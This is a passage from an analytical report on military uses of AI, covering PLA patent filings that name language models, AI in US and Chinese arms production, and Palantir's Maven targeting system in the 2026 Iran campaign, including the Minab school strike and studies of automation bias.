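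Those scores don't show that the remedy worked. BLEU and ROUGE measure how much of a model's wording matches a reference answer, so a wrong answer can still score well. For example, "the brigade has left its base" shares most of its words with "the brigade has not left its base". The developers also showed ChatBIT correctly describing the US Army Research Laboratory where Vicuna-13B gave a wrong answer, but they chose the example themselves.

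### Foreign models in the PLA's filings

PLA institutes filed at least five patent applications in 2024 involving language models and intelligence work. Haver lists the applications and the models named in them.

| Filed in 2024 | Applicant | Proposed use | Foreign models named |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Academy of Military Science, War Research Institute | Turn online reports of political and economic events into data for strategic analysis | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo |
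| September | Academy of Military Science, Systems Engineering Institute | Summarise open-source intelligence cheaply | OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4, several Llama models, Google DeepMind's Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow, Anthropic's Claude |
| September | National University of Defense Technology | Extract events from text | None listed |
| October | National University of Defense Technology | Process satellite images on request | Llama 2 and Code Llama |
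| December | Academy of Military Science, information research centre | Write Chinese news briefs from English websites | Llama and BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience project |

Applicants have not necessarily used the models they name in their applications. Google DeepMind never released Gopher, Chinchilla or Sparrow to the public, so the Systems Engineering Institute probably listed them only as examples of language models. The October application's diagrams include OpenAI's logo, but Haver could not tell whether the engineers had used any of the company's tools. The June application is more specific and discusses fine-tuning a model through OpenAI's interface.

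Research papers give better evidence of use when they report results, as with ChatBIT. Researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar in simulated air combat, and Cheung reports that scores for jamming effectiveness rose by about 25 to 31 per cent. NORINCO researchers have also explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops for training.

Meta's licence forbade military use, but Cheung calls such terms "paper tigers" because Meta had no practical way to enforce them. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep running it on their own computers. OpenAI could in principle close an account used by the PLA, but it would first have to identify the customer.

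### Drone-swarm patents

Researchers studying Chinese patents on drone swarms had already encountered the gap between invention and use. Major Emilie Stuart's *Survey of PRC Drone Swarm Inventions* (2023), published by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, examined China's capacity to develop swarms and the missions they might fly. Stuart defined a swarm as several unmanned aircraft that collaborate on a mission. According to FlightGlobal, an aviation trade publication, she stressed that nobody had yet tested one in combat. Armed forces had flown many drones at once, but people still controlled each aircraft individually. China's leaders had also given little public indication of how swarms might fit into the PLA's plans.

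The institute mentions public demonstrations including a drone light show in Guangzhou in 2018 and a group of drones from Zhejiang University that followed a target through a bamboo forest in 2022. Drones in light shows usually fly programmed routes. Following a target between trees is much closer to what a military swarm would need, because the aircraft must sense their surroundings and adjust.

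In a follow-up study of Chinese academic papers in 2025, the institute judged that the PLA's ideas for swarms were probably more mature than its ideas for pairing drones with crewed aircraft. FlightGlobal reports that the institute found neither "fully realised". Years of patents and papers had therefore shown outsiders that the PLA was interested in swarms, but not when it would have a working one.

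### DeepSeek, Huawei and Nvidia

Reuters (2025) reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records and found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and one that named Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba. Beihang University described in a patent filing using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to deal with small, slow aircraft. NORINCO unveiled a military vehicle, the P60, that ran on DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour.

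Reuters also found that over two years, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology and seven other universities with ties to the defence industry cited Nvidia's A100 chip in 35 patent applications and Huawei's Ascend chips in 15. The United States banned exports of the A100 to China in September 2022, but Reuters could not establish whether the universities had obtained theirs before then. Nvidia replied that small quantities of old, second-hand chips enabled nothing new.

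The engineering university of the PLA Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear and conventional missiles, said in a June 2025 patent application that it had used A100 chips to train software to detect targets in images taken from a distance. If this is true, the university trained a model, which a list of model names alone could not show. The statement does not show which targets the software could find or how often it was wrong.

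The review includes a claim by researchers at Xi'an Technological University that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would have taken human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. At the human rate they gave, a team of planners would spend about 17 seconds on each scenario. No staff could study a battle in that time, so the "assessment" was probably a quick score from a simulation. A commander given these scores would still need to know whether the simulation resembled the real enemy.

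Reuters could not confirm that developers had built all the products described in the documents, or that anyone had fulfilled a PLA tender for packs of robot dogs. Cheung, who studied several hundred PLA tenders from 2025, told Reuters that the military was turning to contractors that claimed to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters found demand for Huawei chips but could not independently confirm the shift.

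### Evidence of intent, ability and use

The filings are good evidence of what individual institutes intend. Engineers at NORINCO and inside the PLA worked on ways to put language models between raw intelligence and commanders, and several institutes did so independently. Haver cautions that her sources don't necessarily represent official PLA policy.

These patents are poor evidence of working systems. In April 2024 the ordnance academy filed another application, with the same lead inventor, for using OpenAI's video generator Sora in psychological operations. OpenAI did not release Sora to the public until that December, so the academy almost certainly did not have access to it when it filed. The intelligence patent is more plausible because ChatGLM was freely available, but Haver's account of it includes no test results.

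Outsiders can also read too much into research papers. The *South China Morning Post* reported that PLA researchers had tested a "military AI" on Baidu's chatbot Ernie. *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*, published in the newsletter Pekingnology, argued that no such AI existed and that the researchers had only typed prompts into a chatbot and printed the answers.

Most of the evidence that the PLA uses these models comes from the companies that sell them. DataExa, a Chinese defence contractor, launched a military model, Tianji, in 2023 and claims it covers more than 70 military tasks. The newsletter China Technosphere reports that DataExa draws on open-source, signals and human intelligence, much like the ordnance academy's design, and that PLA units already use the model to reach decisions in seconds. Another contractor, TRS, lists the PLA's National Defense University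 and the National University of Defense Technology as customers for its open-source intelligence model. TRS made this claim in its annual report, which is somewhat better evidence than an advertisement because investors rely on it. But both customers are teaching and research institutions, so the sales don't show that combat units depend on the software.

TRS's next product bears more directly on nuclear stability. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. By 11 March, Haver reports, TRS was promoting a simulation model that appears to use R1. TRS said it could predict how international crises would escalate and assess "strategic deterrence capabilities". Less than two months was little time to find out how R1 could fail at either task. Haver does not identify a buyer for the simulation model.

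## AI in weapons production

NORINCO, whose ordnance academy patented the intelligence model, is mainly a manufacturer. Arms makers can also use AI in their factories to plan work, look for missing parts, check finished parts and suggest design changes. This software may change how many weapons a state can build and how well its rivals can predict that number, even though it doesn't warn leaders or recommend attacks.

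### How AI could deal with a late valve

In a hypothetical example, a shipyard can't close a section of a submarine's hull until it receives a valve that the supplier has promised in ten weeks. Software compares that promise with the supplier's past deliveries and its stock of metal castings, and estimates that the valve will be six weeks late. The yard's staff had missed the problem because the supplier's database lists the castings, while the hull schedule is in the yard's own database.

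The software then tries many sequences of work, discards those that break a rule (for example, painters cannot start on a compartment before the welders finish) and keeps the one that loses the least time. The yard sends its welders to another section and books the crane for a later date.

At the supplier, sensors record the vibration of the machine that shapes the valves. A model trained on earlier breakdowns estimates that a bearing will probably fail within a month, so the supplier replaces it over a weekend. Other software examines X-ray images of the castings and marks possible cracks for an inspector. A stricter setting catches more bad castings but also rejects more good ones, which causes more delay. A manager who is already late therefore has a reason to prefer a laxer setting, even though a cracked valve could flood the submarine.

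Most of the cracks in the valve start at one sharp corner, and design software proposes a rounder shape. Engineers still have to test the new valve, which may take longer than the original delay.

### Ship OS at the submarine builders

The US Navy is buying software for several of these tasks from Palantir, a data-analysis company that also sells command software to the Pentagon. The programme is called the Shipbuilding Operating System (Ship OS). The US Navy's *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (2025) gives its budget as $448 million. Keel, a supplier in the programme, describes the sum as "up to $448 million in authorized funding", so it is probably a maximum.

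Ship OS combines data from shipyards' and suppliers' existing software without replacing it. A Navy spokesperson quoted in *Navy Partners With Palantir for $448 Million AI Submarine Shipbuilding Deal* (2025) claimed that the system forecasts bottlenecks weeks in advance. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy, Palantir unveil ShipOS in a bid to boost nuclear sub production* (2025), the first contract lasts two years and should reach 100 suppliers. Palantir's pay depends heavily on results, such as cutting the delivery time of a particular valve from 12 months to 10. After the two years, the Navy wants the companies to pay for the software themselves.

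The Navy's best-known claims come from trials. It says that General Dynamics Electric Boat, one of the two American submarine builders, cut submarine schedule planning from 160 hours of manual work to under 10 minutes. Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, which repairs submarines, reportedly cut its material reviews from weeks to under an hour. The Navy did not say how many schedules or reviews the trials covered, or whether any submarine was ready sooner as a result.

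Government auditors have found the shipyards' output to be poor. In *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding* (Oakley, 2026), a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, told lawmakers that as of June 2025 the yards were building one Virginia-class attack submarine a year, half the Navy's goal of two. Both Virginia boats the Navy accepted in 2025 were more than three years late, and the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry nuclear ballistic missiles, is at least 18 months behind its contract date. Repairs also run late. The Washington Examiner's *Navy attack submarine maintenance has been done on time just 11%* (2026) reports on a GAO study of the four public shipyards, including Portsmouth, from fiscal year 2016 to 2025.

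Most of these figures predate Ship OS, so they don't show whether it works, but they give the Navy a baseline for measuring it. Oakley's findings cast doubt on whether the Navy will make that comparison. The Pentagon has spent more than $10 billion since 2018 on the companies that build submarines and their parts. When GAO examined the files for 15 of the most expensive projects, only a few recorded the starting point, the expected result and progress towards it. The file for one $254 million project contained no monthly or quarterly updates. The Navy needed several months just to list its investments, partly because the data sat in different systems. Software that combines these records could help with that problem even if it doesn't speed up construction.

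### Why faster scheduling may not raise output

A production line can go no faster than its slowest necessary step. Suppose a yard builds hull sections, and each section needs a work plan, a team of welders and a set of torpedo tubes. In one year the yard has:

- enough planners for 12 sections
- enough welders for 8
- enough torpedo tubes for 6

A yard that has planners for 12 sections, welders for 8 and tube sets for 6 can build only 6. If new software doubles the planners' capacity to 24, the yard still builds 6. If a second supplier raises the number of tube sets to 10, output rises to 8, the most the welders can complete.

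Scheduling software could raise output if it relieved the bottleneck. Suppose the factory that makes the tubes is idle a quarter of the time because castings arrive late. If the software found those shortages early enough to keep the factory running, output could rise from 6 sets a year to 6 / 0.75 = 8. The plan to connect 100 suppliers may therefore matter more than the ten-minute schedule at Electric Boat.

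Shipbuilders are short of both workers and parts. Oakley reports that they struggle to recruit, train and keep welders, pipefitters and machinists, partly because of low wages. The Maritime Executive's *Anduril and US Navy Invest $6.6B for New Submarine Manufacturing Yard* cites reports that parts such as torpedo tubes are delaying submarines. The Navy has responded with a $2.9 billion contract for a new plant in Maryland, Arsenal-2, and the drone maker Anduril says it will invest another $3.7 billion in it. Anduril calls the plant a "software-defined shipyard" but expects to employ more than 3,100 people there, and production will not start until about 2030.

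The White House claims that Arsenal-2 will add 9 million hours of labour a year, or 15 per cent, which implies that the submarine programme now uses about 60 million. If Electric Boat saved 160 hours of planning every week, it would save 8,320 hours a year, or about 0.014 per cent of that total. A better schedule might save welders far more time than it saves planners, but the Navy's announcement included no figure for this.

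### Planned and actual output at Arsenal-1

Anduril's first large factory, Arsenal-1 in Ohio, builds the Fury, an uncrewed jet designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. According to Defense News' *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (2026), the company announced the factory in January 2025 and planned to start production in July 2026.

| | Plan or claimed capacity | Result |
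|---|---|---|
| Start of production | July 2026 | March 2026 |
| Workforce | About 250 by the end of 2026; 4,008 by 2035 | About 140 in July 2026; more than 300 in October |
| Fury aircraft | Up to 150 a year | First one finished on 27 July 2026; no total given |

The workforce figures come from Anduril. *High-speed combat drone production starts at new US Anduril plant in days* (Stone, 2026) reported the company's year-end workforce target, and *Anduril's Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (J News Network, 2026) reported that the company had passed it by 19 October.

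Anduril's output is harder to judge. Plant Services' *Anduril Industries opens Fury autonomous aircraft manufacturing facility in Ohio* gives the capacity as 150 aircraft a year "in its current configuration", but Anduril executives told Air & Space Forces Magazine in March that reaching 150 would take more shifts and workers (*Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins*). They had no orders for that many and declined to say how many they had built. The Air Force awarded a production contract in June, but the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* lists no published number of aircraft.

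The manager of the production line told WVXU's *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone* (2026) that three shifts could build as many as 12 aircraft a month. The first took about four months. At that pace, the factory would need to have this many under construction at once:

- aircraft in progress = monthly output × months per aircraft = 12 × 4 = 48

If later aircraft took two months each, the number would fall to 24. One finished aircraft shows that the line can build a Fury, but not that suppliers can provide parts for dozens at a time.

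Arsenal-1 is also weak evidence for AI in manufacturing, because Anduril attributes its speed largely to simple design. Matt Grimm, the chief operating officer, told Stone that the company uses aluminium instead of titanium, methods borrowed from recreational boat makers, and an engine already common in business jets.

The schedule affects how much testing comes before production. The Fury prototype first flew at the end of October 2025, and Anduril started production less than five months later, before it had a production contract. Overlapping testing and production saves time if the tests go well, but if they reveal a fault, the company has to repair every aircraft it has already built. Oakley describes a much more expensive case, in which the Navy committed over $3.4 billion to six frigates before completing their basic and functional design, and then stopped work on four of them. A small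 drone puts less money at risk than a frigate, and there is no sign that Anduril skipped any tests. However, the drone's software may be complex even though its airframe is simple.

### AI in Chinese shipbuilding

China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC), the world's largest shipbuilder, builds most of the Chinese navy's major warships. Gu Yiqing, a senior engineer at its merchant-ship design institute, said in China Daily's *Largest shipbuilder exploring automated design* (2026) that CSSC had begun exploring AI for ship design. He thought its many past projects gave it an unmatched supply of training data, but called consolidating that data "fraught with difficulties". PortNews lists other uses he raised, including arranging equipment in crowded compartments, preparing machinery for service and coating ships with robots.

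Gu's account is fairly credible because officials seldom volunteer problems to a state newspaper. It concerns merchant ships, but software that fits pipes into a cargo ship might also be useful for a destroyer. The US Navy is at a similar stage with its next attack submarine. Shephard Media's *US Navy weighs “Super Intelligence” role in designing a quieter SSN(X)* reports that the Navy has asked companies how AI could help with the design and set a deadline of 13 November for replies.

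Claims about Chinese warships are more dramatic and less reliable. According to hi-tech.ua's *Chinese engineers have developed a warship systems designer with artificial intelligence* (2024), researchers at the China Ship Design and Research Center built a program that designs warship systems 300 times faster than people and without errors. The article also claims that shipyards stand idle because designers can't keep up, in which case faster design would raise output. But Cheng (2026), in *China underlines role as world's premier shipbuilder*, reports that Chinese yards completed a record 53.69 million deadweight tons in 2025, up 11.4 per cent from the year before. Deadweight tonnage measures how much ships can carry, so it is weak evidence about warships, but a shortage of designers can hardly have held back the industry as a whole.

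Chinese engineers are also automating ammunition production. *Intelligent assembly automation system for shell assembly and packaging*, a patent filing by Qu, Hu and colleagues (2022), covers a line that paints shells and fits their stabilisers. Conventional machinery could do both jobs, so the word "intelligent" in the title is poor evidence that the line uses AI.

### Whether faster production deters or alarms rivals

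A government that expects a quick victory may think again if its opponent can replace lost weapons. Suppose a defender has 300 drones and loses 100 a month. Its stock would last:

- with no new production: 300 / 100 = 3 months
- with 12 new drones a month: 300 / (100 − 12) ≈ 3.4 months
- with 50 new drones a month: 300 / (100 − 50) = 6 months

An attacker planning a three-month war could almost ignore the middle case, Arsenal-1's claimed maximum output of the Fury. It would have to take the last case seriously, but only if it believed the production figures and doubted that it could bomb the factory.

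The same capacity can harm arms-race stability. A factory limited to 50 drones a year can add at most 150 in three years, but one that could make 150 a year by adding shifts could add up to 450. A cautious rival might prepare for 450 even if the owner had ordered only 150, and the owner might then respond by adding the shifts. Spare capacity could also calm a rivalry, since a government that can build weapons quickly has less need to stockpile them. That would require the rival to see the orders as well as the capacity. Arsenal-1's claimed capacity is public, but the number of aircraft ordered is not.

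For strategic stability, the type of weapon matters more than how fast it is produced. Drones like the Fury, which the Air Force wants mainly for air combat, have little direct effect on nuclear forces. Columbia-class submarines are part of the American second-strike force. In Ellsberg's terms, delivering them on time keeps L1 high for a rival, because enough American missiles would survive a first strike to inflict heavy damage in return. Virginia-class submarines can hunt other submarines, so China or Russia might see a doubling of their production as a threat to its own second-strike force. Ship OS serves the yards that build both classes, so the same improvement in scheduling could reassure one government and frighten another.

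Faster work at a warhead plant could be even more destabilising. A state whose missiles have room for extra warheads could enlarge its arsenal without building new missiles or submarines, leaving little for satellites to photograph. Enough accurate warheads could threaten a rival's missile silos and lower the state's own L1. Neither Ship OS nor Arsenal-1 involves warheads.

A Fury takes months to build and a submarine takes years, so this software would not change how much time leaders have to decide in a crisis that lasts days. Over months and years, reliable schedules might do more for stability than fast ones. A rival that could trust the published delivery dates for American submarines would have less reason to prepare for the worst case, but even the Navy can't currently predict those dates well.

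## The Maven Smart System and AI-assisted targeting

American forces use Palantir's Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, to find targets, choose weapons and follow the results on one screen. They relied on it heavily in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Supporters say it makes strikes faster and better informed, while critics fear that the officers who approve the strikes no longer have time to judge them.

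### From drone video to command software

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defence, set up Project Maven, which used image-recognition software to help them. SDQuebec's *Targeting the future of the DoD’s controversial Project Maven initiative* (2018) dates his founding memo to 26 April 2017.

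Google was an early partner in Maven but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how the programme grew from labelling images to providing command software. Officially, Maven is the whole programme and the Smart System is one of its products, though most people call the product Maven too.

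In 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that the contract would extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or field. A year later, DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Pentagon had raised the contract's ceiling by $795 million because those commands were using Maven more. Defense Daily puts the new total at nearly $1.3 billion and says the latest award runs to May 2029.

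Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims that the number doubles every six months, and CSIS infers from this rate that there would be about 80,000 users a year later. No published count confirms this.

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", a formally approved programme with long-term funding. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, says the change was due by the end of September. The Pentagon has also requested $2.3 billion in its 2027 budget for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. It treats both as central to its programme for connecting all its forces, and that programme also covers nuclear command and control.

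NATO allies also use Maven. The software can limit what each person sees by role and security clearance, which helped alliance members take part in an American exercise in 2023. Staff still need permission to share secret intelligence with allies, and Maven includes a language model that helps them search the disclosure rules.

### How a detection becomes a strike

CSIS and a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps describe roughly the same sequence.

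| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Data intake | Combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents | Maintain many of the underlying records |
| Detection | Image models draw a yellow box around a possible target | Confirm or correct the label |
| Mapping | Shows detections, friendly forces and civilian populations on one map | Compare the sources |
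| Nomination | Carries the chosen object into a digital file for approval | Pick targets, rule out unlawful ones and set priorities |
| Pairing | Ranks aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | Choose one |
| Approval | Sends the request up the chain of command | Approve or reject the strike |
| Damage assessment | Shows new images and stores the findings | Judge whether the strike worked |

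Image models are used mainly for detection. Language models can help at several points because users can question them in ordinary English. They can search documents, look for patterns in thousands of earlier detections and suggest courses of action. Anthropic's Claude has performed these functions so far, although the Pentagon and Anthropic have since fallen out over contract limits on its use.

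A former technology chief for Maven told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. The ordnance academy's patent had a similar aim and carries a similar risk, that the system will misjudge that intent. Such an error is harder to catch than an image model mistaking a bus for a missile launcher, because an analyst cannot check a picture to find out why a launcher moved.

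Reports differ on how much Claude does. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) states that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. The more detailed CSIS account mentions neither task. Defense One (2026) objects to descriptions of a "Claude-based system" running operations, since Claude is one component of Maven.

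Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve every target. This is consistent with the workflow, in which a person acts at each step, but the yellow boxes and rankings still influence what that person chooses.

The few public figures on Maven's accuracy are old. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Air Force Times reported that Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. The image models have probably improved since then, but nobody outside the Pentagon can tell by how much.

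### The 18th Airborne Corps

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is the source of the best-known claim about Maven's efficiency. It examines how the 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding targets, approving strikes and firing live rounds, and developers then revised the software in 90-day cycles.

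Probasco reports that about 20 people in the corps matched the performance of the more than 2,000 in the American cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise, but she gives no source for the comparison and does not specify the measure of performance, which could be targets per day, minutes per target or something else. The corps was also working in exercises, while the Iraq cell was fighting a war.

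*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but the hundredfold difference in her account is in the number of staff.

Army leaders hoped to go further and have firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to strike it. If 20 people shared the work equally and each decision needed only one of them, they would have:

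- time per decision = 20 × 3,600 seconds / 1,000 = 72 seconds

The study also contains evidence that soldiers don't always defer to the software. When changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, they noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. In other cases they switched algorithms off. Unlike most of Maven's later users, these soldiers had helped to build the system and had engineers beside them.

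### The air campaign against Iran

American officials have confirmed the main uses of Maven in the Iran campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said AI helped his staff process information quickly and that people made the final decisions about what to attack and when. Work that had taken hours or days reportedly took minutes.

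American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven but doesn't explain the comparison. The number of strikes is a poor guide to how many targets AI selected. According to Military Times, Maven generated "hundreds" of strike coordinates that day. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits Claude with suggesting about 1,000 targets. Neither account separates new targets from those already on file, and armed forces usually prepare lists of fixed sites long before a war.

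At least one site on file was wrong. On the first day, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Early death counts range from at least 165, in Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), to 175, in Defense One. Many of the dead were children. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March.

The building had once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that a wall separated it from the compound between 2013 and 2016. The Decoder, drawing on the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years late. American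 doctrine allows commanders to order a separate check of the intelligence, known as target vetting, but does not require it, and it is unclear whether they did so.

Accounts of what caused the Minab school strike differ. Former military officials quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people who had supplied old information. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* relays a later Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. According to that report, investigators cited outdated intelligence and misclassification, but also compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. No public evidence shows that software chose the school by itself.

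These accounts are compatible. People failed to correct the record, and a faster process gave others less chance to notice the error. Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. Both strikes in Afghanistan happened before Maven had a language model, so AI can hardly be the whole explanation for such incidents.

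More automation might have prevented the strike. The school had its own website, and some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that software could compare target lists with public maps and flag conflicts for a person to examine. This simple check would require only a link between the two data sets and an officer with time to read the warning.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice more than its reliability warrants. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. In 2003, errors in the automatic tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The units' established practice was to favour the automatic settings.

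People can also trust machines too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn studied both tendencies with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds in each of ten rounds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer.

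The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which had either undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of changing was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

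That conclusion needs care, because changing an answer is often sensible. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, or 53 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to listen to a trained adviser. The experiment shows who was more easily swayed by advice, but it is weaker evidence of who trusted AI too much.

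Kahn and colleagues ran the same test in 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 young people with some university education from the earlier survey. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimated that when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets would follow it 8.3 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 per cent. The unadjusted figures were 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, apparently as shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

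The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this probably overstates their distrust. The cadets' result covers 516 trials. If it included every easier round with AI advice, the expected number would be:

- 236 cadets × 5 easier rounds × 4/9 with AI advice ≈ 524

The close match suggests that the count includes rounds in which the AI gave the same answer as the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right and kept the same answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected its advice.

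Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had reportedly undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent against 4.6 per cent), while reported testing made little difference to how often the public changed theirs. The cadets' response is encouraging if the description is true, but if an armed force shortens its tests and still calls the software tested, its best-trained officers may be the most influenced by the label.

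Neither experiment shows how an officer would behave after hours of approving strikes. The cadets took a survey with a median length of 12 minutes for a little course credit, and the public answered three years earlier, before ChatGPT made AI familiar. The design also couldn't detect errors of omission. The danger at Minab was partly of that kind, because nothing on the planners' screens is known to have warned them about the school.

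### Twenty targets or two hundred

Suppose one team must approve targets for ten hours, or 600 minutes, and handles them one at a time. Its average review time is:

- for 20 targets: 600 / 20 = 30 minutes each
- for 200 targets: 600 / 200 = 3 minutes each

A full check includes comparing old and new images and searching for civilians nearby. If it takes 20 minutes, the team can fully check 30 targets before the deadline. Checking all 200 would take one team 4,000 minutes, so the commander would need seven teams or a longer deadline.

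The team could instead spend 1 minute on each of 180 apparently routine targets and 21 minutes on each of the 20 doubtful ones. This works only if reviewers can recognize the doubtful targets. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to question the Minab site unless they compared new satellite photos with old ones. They would probably have treated it as routine and given it one minute.

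Maven's defenders can argue that the length of a review is a poor measure of its care. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and only 3 per cent analysing it. On those figures, which were an off-the-cuff estimate, a 30-minute review included 54 seconds of analysis. If Maven gathers the data instantly, a 3-minute review could include more than three times as much. The argument is fair except when a relevant fact is in a database that Maven doesn't reach, because the reviewer then has to gather data as part of the check.

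Wikipedia's *Project Maven* cites a senior targeting officer as saying that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, an average of 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes.

### Accuracy, restraint and tempo

Maven gives commanders several ways to avoid mistakes. They can see radar, video and intercepted signals together, find civilian populations on the same map and choose from more weapons, perhaps including a smaller one. They could also use the time saved to check a target again. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates to support this.

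Better software may also make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people make more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose one system wrongly labels 10 per cent of proposed targets and alert reviewers miss a fifth of those errors. A better system mislabels only 2 per cent, but its reviewers have relaxed and miss four-fifths:

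- older system, 20 targets: 20 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.4 mistaken strikes
- better system, 20 targets: 20 × 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.32 mistaken strikes
- better system, 200 targets: 200 × 0.02 × 0.80 = 3.2 mistaken strikes

In this invented case, software that is five times as accurate barely reduces mistakes per strike. If commanders use it to attack ten times as many targets, the total number of mistakes rises eightfold.

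Bad strikes can result from the pace and standard of proof that commanders set, as well as from individual carelessness. Israel used a system called Lavender to search for suspected fighters in Gaza, and early reports suggested that its operators had seconds to approve each strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong and attribute the system's use to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders chose to accept. An unbiased officer who follows such a standard perfectly may still approve a bad strike.

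The evidence suggests that the Pentagon has put more effort into speed than into checking. Its leaders cite targets per hour and numbers of users, while a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by The Decoder warned that human review was underfunded. The U.S. Army official in charge of Maven training said in 2026 that units were receiving the software so fast that instruction had to catch up. One course for instructors ended on 27 February, the day before the war began. This shows that the military adopted Maven widely faster than it trained people to use it, although Central Command had already used the software for years and its planners were not necessarily untrained.

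Even at this pace, an officer can stop an obviously bad strike in seconds, but human approval gives little protection against plausible mistakes, which take longer to find. The case for restraint would be stronger if the Pentagon published the number of mistakes per strike before and after Maven and required full vetting even when the queue was long.

### From Iran to a nuclear rival

Maven's speed against Iran is uncertain evidence of what it could do against a stronger opponent. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and the United States chose when to attack. China or Russia could jam communications, attack satellites and hide their forces better. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets on his front because the rest are camouflaged.

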